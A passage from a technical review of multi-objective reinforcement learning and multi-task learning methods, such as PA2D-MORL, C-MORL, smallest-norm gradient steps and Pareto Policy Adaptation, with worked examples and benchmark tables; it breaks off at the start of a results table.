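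To choose which policies to train, the algorithm divides objective space into angular sectors around a reference point. With two objectives, each sector covers a range of trade-offs between them. Within each sector, the algorithm ranks the policies by their distance from the reference point and picks one of the best few at random. The sectors keep the population spread out, and the random choice makes the algorithm less likely to keep training a policy that has stopped improving.

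Improving every objective at once moves policies toward the front but does little to spread them along it. So after a third of the training, the algorithm switches half of its parallel runs to fine-tuning. It finds the widest gaps between neighboring policies and trains the two policies at the edges of each gap in opposite directions to fill it. It also trains the best policy for each objective further on that objective alone, which extends the ends of the front.

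Hu and Luo compared the method with PGMORL on the same seven tasks, with eight policies training in parallel and six runs per method. The table shows average hypervolumes and their standard deviations.

| Task | PGMORL | PA2D-MORL without fine-tuning | PA2D-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (×10⁶) | 5.78 ± 0.02 | 5.74 ± 0.05 | 5.79 ± 0.02 |
| Hopper, two objectives (×10⁷) | 1.91 ± 0.24 | 2.13 ± 0.07 | 2.21 ± 0.06 |
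| Swimmer (×10⁴) | 2.57 ± 0.60 | 2.97 ± 0.34 | 3.19 ± 0.06 |
| Ant (×10⁶) | 6.28 ± 0.28 | 6.24 ± 0.29 | 6.81 ± 0.17 |
| Walker2d (×10⁶) | 4.85 ± 0.56 | 5.32 ± 0.19 | 5.74 ± 0.12 |
| Humanoid (×10⁷) | 4.48 ± 0.58 | 4.29 ± 0.41 | 5.12 ± 0.27 |
| Hopper, three objectives (×10¹⁰) | 3.77 ± 0.25 | 3.76 ± 0.28 | 3.89 ± 0.19 |

The full method has the highest average on every task, though its leads on HalfCheetah and the three-objective Hopper are within the spread between runs. Its results also vary less between runs on most tasks, and its front is denser on all but HalfCheetah. Hu and Luo suggest that PGMORL's prediction model tends to get stuck in local optima.

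Without fine-tuning (the middle column), PA2D-MORL beats PGMORL on three tasks and falls slightly behind on the other four, which complicates that explanation. The computed direction alone is about as good as the forecasts, so much of the advantage comes from filling the gaps. A version of PGMORL with the same fine-tuning would show how much each part contributes, but the comparison does not include one.

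PGMORL and PA2D-MORL both train on weighted sums, which cannot steer a policy toward a dent in the front, such as the mixed mining site B. Hu and Luo point out that their archive filters by dominance rather than weighted score, so it would keep B if a policy happened to reach it during training.

### C-MORL: extending the front from a few policies

*Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses limits instead of weights to move along the front. Its method, C-MORL, first trains a small number of policies with fixed preference vectors, six in most experiments, and also stores intermediate versions. It then selects five or six nondominated policies to extend. It always includes the best policy for each objective and fills the remaining places with policies whose neighbors on the front are farthest away.

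Each selected policy gets one extension run per objective. The run maximizes that objective while every other return must stay above 90% of its value at the previous step. For example, a policy with returns of (100, 50) that is trained on the first objective may let the second fall to 45. If it does, the next step may let it fall to 40.5. The policy thus slides along the front in small steps, and C-MORL can store a version from each one. To enforce the limits, it adds a term for each constrained objective:

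maximize G₁ + (1/t) · Σ log(Gᵢ − 0.9 Gᵢ,previous)

Here G₁ is the return being maximized, the sum runs over the other objectives, and t is a constant that Liu and colleagues set to 20. As one of those other returns approaches its limit, the logarithm falls toward minus infinity and outweighs any gain in G₁.

The number of extension runs is the number of selected policies times the number of objectives, so it grows linearly in each. With nine objectives and six selected policies, C-MORL does 54 extension runs per round, whereas a fine grid requires tens of thousands of runs. However, the 54 runs may not cover a nine-objective front as well as the grid does. Liu and colleagues report that in some benchmarks the constrained steps don't push policies far enough in certain directions, which leaves parts of the front unexplored.

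C-MORL had the largest hypervolume on all ten test problems and the highest expected utility on nine. Every method had the same short budget, 1.5 to 2.5 million steps on the continuous tasks. The table shows expected utility on five of the ten problems. The two building tasks involve heating a 23-zone building, with objectives for comfort, energy cost and sudden changes in power use. The nine-objective version measures these three separately for each of three floors.

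| Task | C-MORL | PGMORL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, two objectives | 256 | 234 | 233 |
| Ant, two objectives | 429 | 81 | 428 |
| Humanoid, two objectives | 478 | 406 | 475 |
| Building, three objectives | 10,200 | 9,300 | 9,600 |
| Building, nine objectives | 3,500 | over 100 hours | 3,460 |

PGMORL did not finish the nine-objective task within the 100-hour limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the computation needed to score candidate fronts repeatedly, which rises steeply with the number of objectives. The short budget probably contributed to PGMORL's very low score on Ant, because it left little time for further generations after the warm-up.

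C-MORL's lead over the strongest alternative is often small. On Ant and Humanoid, it is well within the spread between runs. On the nine-objective building task, the closest competitor, a single preference-conditioned policy called Q-Pensieve, came within about 1% of C-MORL's expected utility. C-MORL's hypervolume there was 9% larger, but hypervolume multiplies across objectives, so a gain of about 1% on each of the nine would produce that difference.

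### What a menu of policies is worth

Keeping many policies lets people inspect them. Each policy has measured returns, so a user with a new preference vector gets the one with the highest weighted score, without relying on how a network responds to weights it has not seen. Users can also look through the policies themselves, and an engineer can delete any that break a safety rule. When Liu and colleagues ran Q-Pensieve, which trains a single policy for all preferences, on the three-objective Ant task with a grid of preference vectors, most of the vectors led to returns that were dominated by those from other vectors. An engineer could reduce this problem by testing the single policy at many weightings and storing the inputs that work best, but that would also mean building a set of tested options.

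An archive that discards every dominated policy will tend to keep policies that scored well by luck, so the best entries need a second test before anyone relies on them. Choosing from a set of separate policies also makes it awkward to change preferences while a robot is running. Xu and colleagues note that moving from one family of policies to another requires a hard switch, which for the walker can mean a different gait.

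Storage is a fairly small problem for robot controllers. Liu and colleagues tested C-MORL with limits of 20 to 200 stored policies. On the two-objective Humanoid task, 20 policies did as well as any larger number. On the three-objective Ant task, going from 20 to 200 raised hypervolume by 16% but expected utility by only 4%. Fruit Tree Navigation, where many fruits are optimal, needed more than 20, and the extra policies raised expected utility from 6.14 to 6.53. Envelope Q-learning reached 6.15 in the same comparison with a single network, about the same as C-MORL with 20 policies. Storage is a bigger problem for language models, where each extra policy may be another copy of a very large network.

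Training takes more computing resources. Xu and colleagues ran their experiments on cloud machines with 96 virtual processors and 86.4 GB of memory. PGMORL's policies also learn less from each other than the weightings in Envelope Q-learning do. Each policy has its own store of recent experience, according to *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023), and Xu and colleagues list sharing experience as future work. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) says that such methods are all designed to learn from scratch, so a company that already has one good controller for speed and another for efficiency cannot easily start from those.

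A method can produce a menu of policies without maintaining a population. In *Multi-Policy Pareto Front Tracking Based Online and Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Che and colleagues (2025) first train a separate policy for each objective. Starting from each policy, they move along the front by alternating between steps that improve all the objectives except the one it was trained on and steps that improve all of them, saving policies as they go. They then train more policies to fill the widest gaps. Because the method can also reuse old experience, which PPO discards, it needed up to 78% fewer interactions with the simulator than the methods they compared it with, and they report larger hypervolumes on seven robot tasks.

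## Gradient steps that improve every objective: Pareto multi-task learning

The common ascent direction that Hu and Luo compute for their policies comes from an older technique, the multiple-gradient method. Jörg Fliege and Benar Fux Svaiter published one version in 2000 and Jean-Antoine Désidéri another in 2012, both for general optimization problems. Most of the evidence for and against the method comes from multi-task learning, in which one neural network learns several tasks at once, such as labeling the objects in a street photograph and estimating how far away they are. Each task has a loss, a number that measures the network's errors. Training tries to lower losses rather than raise rewards, but the mathematics is otherwise the same.

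### The shortest average of the gradients

Let gᵢ be the gradient of objective i. When the parameters move along some direction d, objective i changes at the rate gᵢ · d, which is positive if the objective improves. A cautious way to choose d is to make the smallest of these rates as large as possible:

maximize, over all d of length at most 1, the smallest gᵢ · d

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) presents the method in this form. The problem has as many unknowns as the network has parameters, possibly millions. An equivalent problem, called its dual, has only one unknown per objective. It looks for the weights that make the average of the gradients as short as possible:

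minimize ‖α₁g₁ + … + αₘgₘ‖², where the weights αᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1

Call this shortest average g\*. If g\* is zero, the policy is Pareto stationary and has no common ascent direction. If g\* is not zero, it is itself a common ascent direction. Moving slightly from g\* toward any gradient gᵢ gives another weighted average of the gradients, which cannot be shorter than g\*, so gᵢ · g\* must be at least ‖g\*‖². Since ‖g\*‖² is positive, every objective rises along g\*. The weighted average of the products gᵢ · g\* equals ‖g\*‖², so no product with a positive weight can exceed ‖g\*‖², and all objectives with positive weight rise at the same rate.

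Take a policy with two parameters and two objectives, whose gradients are g₁ = (4, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). With equal weights the average is (1.5, 0.5). Along it, the first objective rises at a rate of 4 × 1.5 = 6, but the second changes at −1.5 + 0.5 = −1, so it gets worse. For two objectives, the smallest-norm weights have a simple formula:

α₁ = (g₂ − g₁) · g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

If the result is below 0 or above 1, it is clipped to the nearer of the two. Here g₂ − g₁ is (−5, 1), so α₁ = 6/26 = 3/13 and α₂ = 10/13. The weighted average is (2/13, 10/13), and both objectives rise at a rate of 8/13, or about 0.62.

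The first gradient is almost three times as long as the second, so it dominates the step under equal weights. The smallest-norm weights correct for this by giving the first gradient less than a third of the second's weight. The correction slows the first objective, which would have risen almost ten times as fast with equal weights and the same step size.

It also makes the result depend on units. Suppose an engineer records the first reward in units one tenth as large, so that its gradient becomes (40, 0). Its weight drops to about 0.025, and both objectives now rise at about 0.95 in the recorded units. In the old units, the first objective rises at only 0.095, less than a sixth of its previous rate. The choice of units therefore acts as a preference between the objectives, even though the method doesn't require the user to state one. In practice, programmers often rescale the gradients first,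 as Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) point out in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*. The method still reaches a Pareto stationary point after rescaling, though possibly a different one.

Pareto stationarity is a weak guarantee. Any point where two objectives' gradients point in opposite directions is Pareto stationary. For example, if a policy has a single parameter and the gradients are 1 and −2, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 cancel them. No small step from there improves both objectives, but a very different policy may still be better on both. The user also can't choose where the method stops, because the end point depends on the starting parameters and the path from there.

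### Bringing the method to deep networks

Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, made this practical for large networks. Their solver starts with equal weights and a small table of the inner products between all pairs of gradients. It finds the gradient with the smallest inner product with the current weighted average, shifts weight toward it using the two-objective formula, and repeats until the shifts become negligible. Once the table is complete, the solver's running time doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

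Computing the gradients is the slower part, because each task needs its own backward pass. Sener and Koltun avoid this for networks where all tasks share a large body and only the last layers are task-specific. They differentiate each loss with respect to the output of the shared body instead of its parameters, which takes a single pass for all tasks. They prove that, under a mild condition, the resulting weights still give either a Pareto stationary point or a direction that improves every task. With 40 tasks, this shortened training from 430 hours to 16.

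Those 40 tasks came from CelebA, a collection of 200,000 face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The method's average error was 8.25%, compared with 9.62% for an equally weighted sum and 8.77% for 40 separate networks. Sener and Koltun also trained a network to read two overlapping handwritten digits. It correctly identified 97.3% of the left digits and 95.9% of the right ones, as good as two separate networks, and none of the fixed weightings they tried came close. They concluded that a weighted sum makes sense only when tasks do not compete, which is rare.

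The same step works with policy gradients, as in Pareto Policy Adaptation, and related conflict-aware updates now exist for language models.

### One region of the front per network

*Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (Lin, Zhen and colleagues, 2019) extends the method so that separate runs end on different parts of the front, which gives users a choice of trade-offs instead of a single balanced network. It uses several unit vectors from the origin of the loss space, for example five that evenly divide the right angle between two loss axes. These preference directions describe the desired ratio of the losses, whereas preference vectors usually describe how much each loss counts. The direction (1, 0) therefore favors the second task, because it leads to solutions with a small second loss and possibly a large first one.

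Each loss vector belongs to the direction with which it forms the smallest angle. This divides the loss space into wedge-shaped regions, one per direction. For the run assigned to direction uₖ, staying inside the region means satisfying

Gⱼ = (uⱼ − uₖ) · L ≤ 0 for every other direction uⱼ

where L is the vector of losses. With the directions (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1), a network with losses (0.9, 0.3) belongs to the first region. If training lowers its first loss to 0.6, it crosses into the middle one.

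Each region has its own constrained subproblem, which is to find a network that no other network in the region dominates. At each step, the algorithm looks for a direction that lowers every loss and lowers Gⱼ for each active constraint, meaning each one that the network violates or is about to violate. The dual of this problem is the smallest-norm problem again, with the gradients of the active constraints added to those of the losses. With two losses and five active constraints, there are seven weights to find, however many parameters the network has.

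The full procedure, Algorithm 1 in their paper, runs as follows for each preference direction:

1. Start from random parameters.
2. Move toward the assigned region by applying the smallest-norm rule to the violated constraints alone, until the network is inside or a limit on steps runs out. The losses may rise during this phase.
3. Compute the gradients of all losses and active constraints, solve for the weights, and take a step against the weighted average. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

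The runs are independent, so they can go in parallel, and they produce one network per direction. When Lin and colleagues left out the second step, they no longer found solutions near the ends of the front. Some runs probably got stuck at a border between regions, because an update that lowers both the losses and the constraints is harder to find than one that lowers only the constraints.

### A concave front, and then real images

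Lin and colleagues first tested the algorithm on two artificial losses:

f₁(x) = 1 − exp(−‖x − c‖²) and f₂(x) = 1 − exp(−‖x + c‖²)

where c is a fixed vector of length 1. The point x = c has losses of (0, 0.98), and x = −c has the reverse. Halfway between them, at x = 0, both losses are 0.63. No point dominates this compromise, but under equal weights it scores 0.63, while either extreme scores 0.49. The whole front is concave in this way, like the mining company's front with its mixed site B, so no weighting selects anything between the two ends.

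In 100 runs with random weights, the weighted sum found only the extremes of the Pareto front. All ten runs of Sener and Koltun's method ended near the middle of the front, while ten runs of Pareto multi-task learning spread out along it.

The gradient methods can reach a compromise that weighted sums miss because, although each step is a step on a weighted sum, the weights change along the way. At x = 0 the two gradients cancel, so an equally weighted sum has no slope there. But that point is a peak of the summed loss along the line between c and −c, so after the slightest displacement, ordinary training moves to one of the ends. The smallest-norm method stops at any point on the line, because at each point some weighting makes the gradients cancel.

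For image classification, Lin and colleagues overlaid pairs of handwritten digits, pairs of clothing items, or one of each, and trained a small network to identify both items. In their plots, Pareto multi-task learning produces a range of trade-offs and beats fixed weights and two methods that adjust the weights during training. Sener and Koltun's method also found good solutions, but they were closer together. Two separate networks were hard to beat, and on the mixture of digits and clothing they dominated almost every shared network because the two tasks were too different to share one well.

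A test on driving data has exact figures. The network had to estimate a car's position and orientation from camera images.

| Method | Position error (m) | Rotation error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate networks | 8.39 | 2.46 |
| Weighted sum, weights (0.25, 0.75) | 9.93 | 2.18 |
| Weighted sum, weights (0.5, 0.5) | 7.84 | 2.31 |
| Weighted sum, weights (0.75, 0.25) | 7.59 | 2.62 |
| Pareto multi-task, direction (1, 0) | 8.41 | 1.77 |
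| Pareto multi-task, direction (0.71, 0.71) | 7.72 | 2.16 |
| Pareto multi-task, direction (0, 1) | 7.29 | 2.34 |

Each of the three Pareto networks dominates one of the weighted sums, but the comparison included only three weightings. The advantage was smaller on face photographs with three tasks (gender, race and age), where the balanced Pareto network was less than half a percentage point more accurate than an equally weighted sum on gender and race, and very slightly worse on age.

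Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires many more networks as tasks are added. If five networks cover one dimension of the front, three tasks need 25 networks and four need 125, each trained separately. Lin's later work replaces them with a single network. Lin and colleagues also report that losses on very different scales cause problems. When they made one artificial loss 50 times as large as the other, most of the solutions crowded toward the smaller loss. In the same test, Sener and Koltun's method leaned toward the larger loss. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the larger gradient, which is puzzling because the smallest-norm formula gives a longer gradient less weight.

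Finally, the algorithm spreads out the solutions' training losses, but users care about accuracy on new data. When the network was large enough to memorize its training images, all solutions had training losses close to zero. These losses still formed a well-spread front, but the networks did worse on test images.

### Does a well-tuned weighted sum do just as well?

By 2022 many gradient methods for multi-task learning had appeared, and most of the papers reported that their methods beat weighted sums. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues tested these claims on large translation datasets in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022). They trained one network to translate English into both French and Chinese, and kept it small so that the languages would compete for its capacity. They ran weighted sums with nine weightings at six learning rates each (54 runs)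 and compared the resulting front with five other methods, including Sener and Koltun's.

All five methods ended up on the front that the weighted sums had already traced. In most runs, their weights barely changed during training, so in effect they were weighted sums too. When Xin and colleagues replaced Chinese with Romanian, which had far less data, weights near (0.3, 0.7) gave the best test results on both languages, and none of the gradient methods reached those weights. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the gradient methods fell clearly below the front.

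Xin and colleagues suspect that earlier papers compared new methods with poorly tuned baselines. The published errors on CelebA support this suspicion. They range from 8.7% to 10.0% for weighted sums, and from 8.25% (Sener and Koltun's own figure) to 10.8% for the smallest-norm method, a wider range than the gap between the two methods in most of the papers. Xin and colleagues measured 9.2% for weighted sums and 9.5% for the smallest-norm method. In their translation tests, a coarse search over learning rates changed the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did, so repeating each run with a few different seeds does not reveal poor tuning.

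A fair comparison also has to include the time spent searching for weights. The smallest-norm method ran at 4.8 steps per second against 11.5 for a weighted sum, so one run takes as long as about two and a half weighted-sum runs. That is still less time than trying nine weightings, if the user wants one balanced network and has no particular trade-off in mind. Xin and colleagues call their own grid search computationally prohibitive. As an alternative, they use the extra computation for a larger network. Quadrupling the depth slowed training to 5.5 steps per second and improved the entire front, which no gradient method did.

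Kurin and colleagues go further and defend the plain sum of losses, with no weights to tune. When they added standard measures against overfitting, such as stopping early and penalizing large parameters, none of the gradient methods consistently beat the plain sum on three image datasets. They also tested reinforcement learning on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. With 50 tasks, one run took about 15 hours for the plain sum and more than a week for three of the gradient methods, but success rates did not differ significantly. They argue that the gradient methods mainly prevent overfitting. The smallest-norm method can stop at any Pareto stationary point, while a weighted sum with fixed weights can stop at far fewer points, so the gradient method often stops before the network has fully fitted its training data.

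The two critiques disagree about Cityscapes, where one loss is about ten times as large as the other. Kurin and colleagues found the unweighted sum of the losses good enough, while most of the best trade-offs in Xin and colleagues' tests came from giving the larger loss a weight below 0.2. Part of the difference may arise because Kurin and colleagues allowed each performance measure to come from a different point in training, which hides any trade-off between the measures in a single trained network.

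### What weighted sums miss in theory

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, reply with proofs for linear networks in which k tasks share one hidden layer of width q. If q is at least k, the network can fit every task as well as any linear model could, so the front is a single point that any positive weights reach. They note that the same holds for nonlinear networks that are wide enough. If q is smaller than k, the tasks compete. In the two cases they analyze, q = 1 and q = k − 1, the achievable results form up to 2^(k−1) intersecting curved surfaces. These surfaces can form a valley where they meet. No weighted sum can reach a Pareto-optimal point at the bottom of a valley, and such points tend to be the ones that balance the tasks.

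Each task's best predictions form a vector. For q = 1, the paper shows that the front stays on one surface exactly when the signs of some of these vectors can be flipped so that no pair has a negative inner product. With two tasks, flipping at most one vector is always enough.

With three tasks, flipping vectors can fail to remove every conflict, for example when each vector points against the other two. Flipping one vector changes the sign of its dot products with the other two and leaves the third dot product unchanged, so the number of negative dot products can fall from three to one but never to zero. The translation experiments of Xin and colleagues had only two tasks each, so this problem could not have arisen in them.

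Hu and colleagues also report that, on a real dataset, gradient methods found balanced solutions that weighted sums did not. Their other remedy is to randomize between networks, which fills the valleys just as the mining company's coin toss fills the dent around B.

These results are compatible with the critiques, because weighted sums can miss parts of a front even if the missing parts have rarely mattered on the benchmarks researchers have tried. Much of this evidence transfers poorly to multi-objective reinforcement learning, however. Tasks in a shared network compete for capacity, so a larger network can reduce or remove the conflict. When a robot has to choose between speed and energy, the conflict comes from physics, and a larger network cannot remove it. Meta-World belongs with the multi-task case because its tasks are separate problems, and average success rates do not measure the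 range of trade-offs. Xin and colleagues leave reinforcement learning as an open question.

Recent work has mostly accepted the critics' practical point and turned to finding good weights efficiently. *AutoScale* (2025) acknowledges that weighted sums miss non-convex parts of the front, but cites several large studies in which they did as well as the specialized methods or better. It proposes a way to find suitable weights within a single training run. *AHA* (2025), which describes a system for detecting highlights in live video, cites similar evidence to justify fixed weights. Equal weights have less support. *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning* (2026) considers a simple sum insufficient when the tasks' losses and gradients differ greatly in scale, and treats random weights as a baseline that any new method should beat.

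*SIMS* (2026) says the gradient methods have strong theoretical guarantees but does not use them, because computing and storing a gradient for every task takes too much time and memory. It builds on scalarization instead, and cites the smoothed Tchebycheff score as a way to reach the concave parts of a front with ordinary training on a single loss.

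## Inferring and matching preferences: Pareto Policy Adaptation

Pareto Policy Adaptation (PPA) brings the smallest-norm step into reinforcement learning and, unlike the plain method, tries to let users influence where on the front training ends. Kyriakis and colleagues wanted a compromise between training on one weighted sum, which requires someone to supply the weights, and training a population of policies. PPA trains one policy, infers a preference vector for it during training, and then steers that vector toward what users want. It assumes linear preferences, so its target is the convex coverage set.

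### Algorithm 1: a gradient for each objective and one step

The basic algorithm extends REINFORCE and repeats four operations:

1. Run the current policy for some episodes and record every reward.
2. For each objective m, compute the policy gradient gₘ from these rewards.
3. Find the weights ω\*, non-negative and summing to one, that make the average ω₁g₁ + … + ω_M g_M as short as possible.
4. Move the parameters along this average, which is a common ascent direction unless it is zero.

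Kyriakis and colleagues call ω\* the inferred preferences. They credit Simone Parisi and colleagues with a similar optimization problem for policy gradients in 2014. PPA adds a loss function that uses the solution to this problem.

With two objectives, the closed formula from multi-task learning gives the weights. With more, the algorithm uses projected gradient descent, which alternates between shortening the average and making the weights valid again. The derivative of the squared length with respect to ωₘ is 2gₘ · (ω₁g₁ + … + ω_M g_M), so the shortening step has to subtract:

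ωₘ ← ωₘ − η gₘ · (ω₁g₁ + … + ω_M g_M)

where η is a step size. The projection then subtracts the same number τ from every weight and sets negative results to zero, with τ chosen so that the weights sum to one.

The printed pseudocode has a plus sign where there should be a minus, which would make the average longer. For the gradients (4, 0) and (−1, 1) from the previous section, the correct weights are about (0.23, 0.77). Starting from equal weights with η = 0.05, subtraction gives (0.2, 0.55), and the projection changes this to (0.325, 0.675). A second round gives (0.26, 0.74). With the plus sign, the weights go to (0.675, 0.325), then (0.96, 0.04), then (1, 0). The policy would then follow only the first gradient, and the second objective would fall.

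The pseudocode also solves for τ before the shortening step, when it should do so after. Even with the right sign, the first round would then end with weights of 0.2 and 0.55, which sum to 0.75 instead of 1. The wrong sign and the wrong order are probably both typesetting errors, because the paper's text describes a minimization, its formula for two objectives is correct, and Hu and Luo give the same solver with a minus sign and the projection last. Only one of the paper's seven test domains has more than two objectives, so the two-objective formula would have been enough for the other six.

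### A loss that pulls the weights toward a target

Algorithm 1 gives users no control over the weights it ends with. PPA therefore trains the policy to maximize

L(θ) = average over w of [ λ · Σₘ ω\*ₘ(θ) Vₘ(θ) − (1 − λ) · ‖ω\*(θ) − w‖² ]

Here Vₘ is the policy's return on objective m, w is a preference vector drawn from the users' distribution, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The first term rewards the policy for high returns under its own inferred weights. The second penalizes it when those weights are far from the users'.

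Kyriakis and colleagues say that this adapts a policy to any distribution over preferences, but the penalty depends on the distribution only through its mean. The average squared distance to a set of points equals the squared distance to their mean plus a constant. If half the users care only about speed and half only about energy, the target is (0.5, 0.5), exactly as if everyone wanted an even balance. (A figure caption in the paper describes the target as the geometric median, which would be right for plain distances but not for squared ones.)

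When preferences are linear, the average utility of a single fixed policy is the dot product of the users' mean preference vector and the policy's return vector, so it doesn't depend on how widely preferences vary around the mean. Ordinary training with the mean preferences as fixed weights therefore already maximizes the users' average utility. The adaptation loss cannot improve on that objective, so any advantage has to come from optimizing it more reliably.

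### Differentiating through the solver

Following the gradient of this loss requires computing how ω\* changes with the policy's parameters. For more than two objectives, an iterative solver computes ω\*, and back-propagating through perhaps thousands of iterations would be slow. Kyriakis and colleagues instead use implicit differentiation, which requires only the final solution and the conditions it satisfies.

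A policy with one parameter shows the idea. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, with returns

V₁ = −(1 − θ)² and V₂ = −(1 + θ)²

The gradients are g₁ = 2(1 − θ) and g₂ = −2(1 + θ). They have opposite signs, so the right weights cancel them, and the optimality condition is ω₁g₁ + (1 − ω₁)g₂ = 0. This condition must still hold after a small change in θ, so its derivative is also zero:

ω₁′ (g₁ − g₂) + ω₁ g₁′ + (1 − ω₁) g₂′ = 0

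Since g₁ − g₂ is 4 and both g₁′ and g₂′ are −2, ω₁′ is 1/2. Solving the condition directly gives ω₁ = (1 + θ)/2, which has the same derivative.

In the general case, the conditions must also keep the weights non-negative and make them sum to one. Each of these M + 1 constraints adds an auxiliary variable called a multiplier. Differentiating the conditions gives a linear system whose 2M + 1 unknowns are the changes in the M weights and the M + 1 multipliers. With five objectives, the system has 11 unknowns, regardless of how many iterations the solver took.

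The terms g₁′ and g₂′ are second derivatives of the returns. The method needs them because the inferred weights depend on the parameters only through the gradients. If the algorithm treated the gradients as constants, the weights would appear constant too, and the penalty would have no effect. For a network with d parameters, the second derivatives of each return form a d × d matrix. Kyriakis and colleagues avoid building it by solving the small system first and then differentiating a single number computed from the inner products between gradients. Their networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units. They found that tanh units, a common choice in reinforcement learning, slowed training, and they suspect the second derivatives were the cause.

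The printed formula omits a factor of 2 that appears in its derivation. In the example, it would give 1/4 instead of 1/2, which weakens the pull on the weights but doesn't change its direction. More fundamentally, the system has no unique solution when a policy is stationary and one of its weights is zero. This happens at θ = 1, where the first objective is at its maximum and ω₁ abruptly stops rising. Sampling can also cause an error, because a program that differentiates the REINFORCE formula a second time with the recorded episodes held fixed ignores how the parameters affect which episodes occur. Kyriakis and colleagues do not describe a correction for this.

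### What the inferred weights mean

The theory behind PPA does not establish Kyriakis and colleagues' conclusion that Algorithm 1 learns policies in the convex coverage set. They correctly prove that every policy in this set is Pareto stationary, and that the weights that cancel its gradients are the preferences for which it is best. But their conclusion requires the converse, that every Pareto stationary policy is in the set, which is false in general. For example, most networks choose discrete actions with a softmax function. When such a policy gives almost all probability to one action in each state, its gradients are close to zero, so it is nearly stationary even if those actions are terrible for every objective.

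Later papers distinguish more carefully between stationarity and optimality. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats stationarity as necessary for optimality but sufficient only in convex problems, and most problems with neural-network policies are non-convex. It describes finding even a weakly Pareto-optimal policy in non-convex problems as NP-hard, so no efficient general algorithm is known. *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025) uses the same ascent direction, but calls the resulting policy only a "Pareto-approximation policy" in the non-convex case.

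The word "inferred" is also misleading. In Envelope Q-learning, Yang and colleagues inferred hidden weights from the reward an agent received on a new task, so their estimates depended on someone's preferences. Algorithm 1 computes ω\* entirely from the policy's gradients, with no information about what anyone prefers.

At a Pareto-optimal policy in the convex coverage set, the inferred weights represent preferences for which that policy is best. In the one-parameter example, the policy θ = 0.6 is best for someone with its inferred weights, (0.8, 0.2). Away from stationarity, the weights mostly compensate for the lengths and angles of the gradients and don't represent anyone's preferences. With the gradients (4, 0) and (−1, 1), the first weight was 0.23, and it fell to 0.025 when the first reward was recorded in units one tenth as large. Expressing the same preferences in the new units would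 require a weight of about 0.029. This difference grows with the imbalance between the gradients.

Noise distorts the weights further. Suppose two objectives both have a true gradient of 1, so any weighting gives a step of 1. If the estimate of the second gradient is 3 half the time and −1 the other half, it is correct on average. When the estimate is 3, the solver puts all the weight on the first objective and takes a step of 1. When it is −1, the solver cancels the two gradients and takes no step. The average step is therefore half of what it should be. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) addresses this bias with a method called MoCo, which tracks the gradients and weights over time instead of solving for them again from each sample. The paper proves that MoCo converges to a Pareto stationary point in non-convex problems and extends the method to actor-critic training.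 MoCo appeared after PPA, which has no comparable guarantee.

Kyriakis and colleagues also argue that once the inferred weights match the desired ones, each step improves all objectives. This is true while the match is exact and the policy is not yet stationary, because the desired weighted sum of the gradients is then their smallest-norm average. Before the weights match, a step can lower an objective. With the gradients (4, 0) and (−1, 1), for example, a step for a user who wants equal weights lowers the second objective.

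### A reward term that favors the extremes

In the argument about matching weights, ω\* is fixed, but in the loss it varies with the policy. In the one-parameter example, a user with equal weights should get the balanced policy θ = 0, whose returns are (−1, −1). The extreme policy θ = 1 is worse for this user because its returns, (0, −4), average −2 instead of −1. But its inferred weights are (1, 0), which give it a score of 0, so the reward term of the loss favors the extreme policy.

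With λ = 0.5, the balanced policy has a loss value of −0.5. The extreme policy has a penalty of 0.5, which is weighted by half, so its loss value is −0.25. Since PPA maximizes the loss value, it would choose the extreme policy over the balanced one the user wants. It would choose the balanced policy only if λ were below 1/3.

This is a general property of the reward term, because the best attainable weighted score is a convex function of the weights and so is highest when all the weight is on one objective. A programmer can remove the problem by holding the inferred weights constant in the reward term and letting only the penalty change them. Kyriakis and colleagues do not say whether they did this, and they do not report the value of λ.

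### Seven domains and a table of results

For the experiments, Kyriakis and colleagues built the loss into PPO and ran every agent with ten random seeds. They used seven domains:

- A 16 × 16 grid in which the agent earns 1 for reaching the opposite corner and loses 0.1 per move.
- Deep Sea Treasure, with treasure and time as the two objectives.
- Super Mario, with the same five kinds of reward as in the tests of Envelope Q-learning.
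- Four simulated robots in MuJoCo (Humanoid, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant), each with two rewards.

The grid is a weak test because the shortest path is best for both objectives, so the front is a single point. For the robots, the first reward is forward movement. The main text describes the second as the energy the robot consumes, whereas the appendix describes it as a bonus for moving in circles. Training lasted 500,000 frames on the two grid-based problems and a million on the others.

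The ablations compare PPA with Algorithm 1 alone and with agents trained on fixed weightings of (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). On the simple grid, PPA had the highest reward and the lowest time penalty. In Deep Sea Treasure, no other agent dominated PPA, though PPA did not dominate the agent with equal weights. On the robots, PPA had the best dominance and utility, except that the agent with weights (0.75, 0.25) had slightly higher utility on Hopper. That agent did very badly on HalfCheetah, which Kyriakis and colleagues take as evidence against choosing weights by hand.

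They also compared PPA with five earlier methods: the Pareto Following Algorithm (PFA), two Q-networks that take weights as inputs (CN-OLS and CN-DER), Envelope Q-learning and PGMORL. The table shows PPA's result next to the best result among these five. Higher is better in every column. Dominance is the average share of comparisons in which an agent's rewards dominate another agent's.

| Domain | Hypervolume: PPA | Hypervolume: best baseline | Dominance: PPA | Dominance: best baseline | Utility: PPA | Utility: best baseline |
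|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
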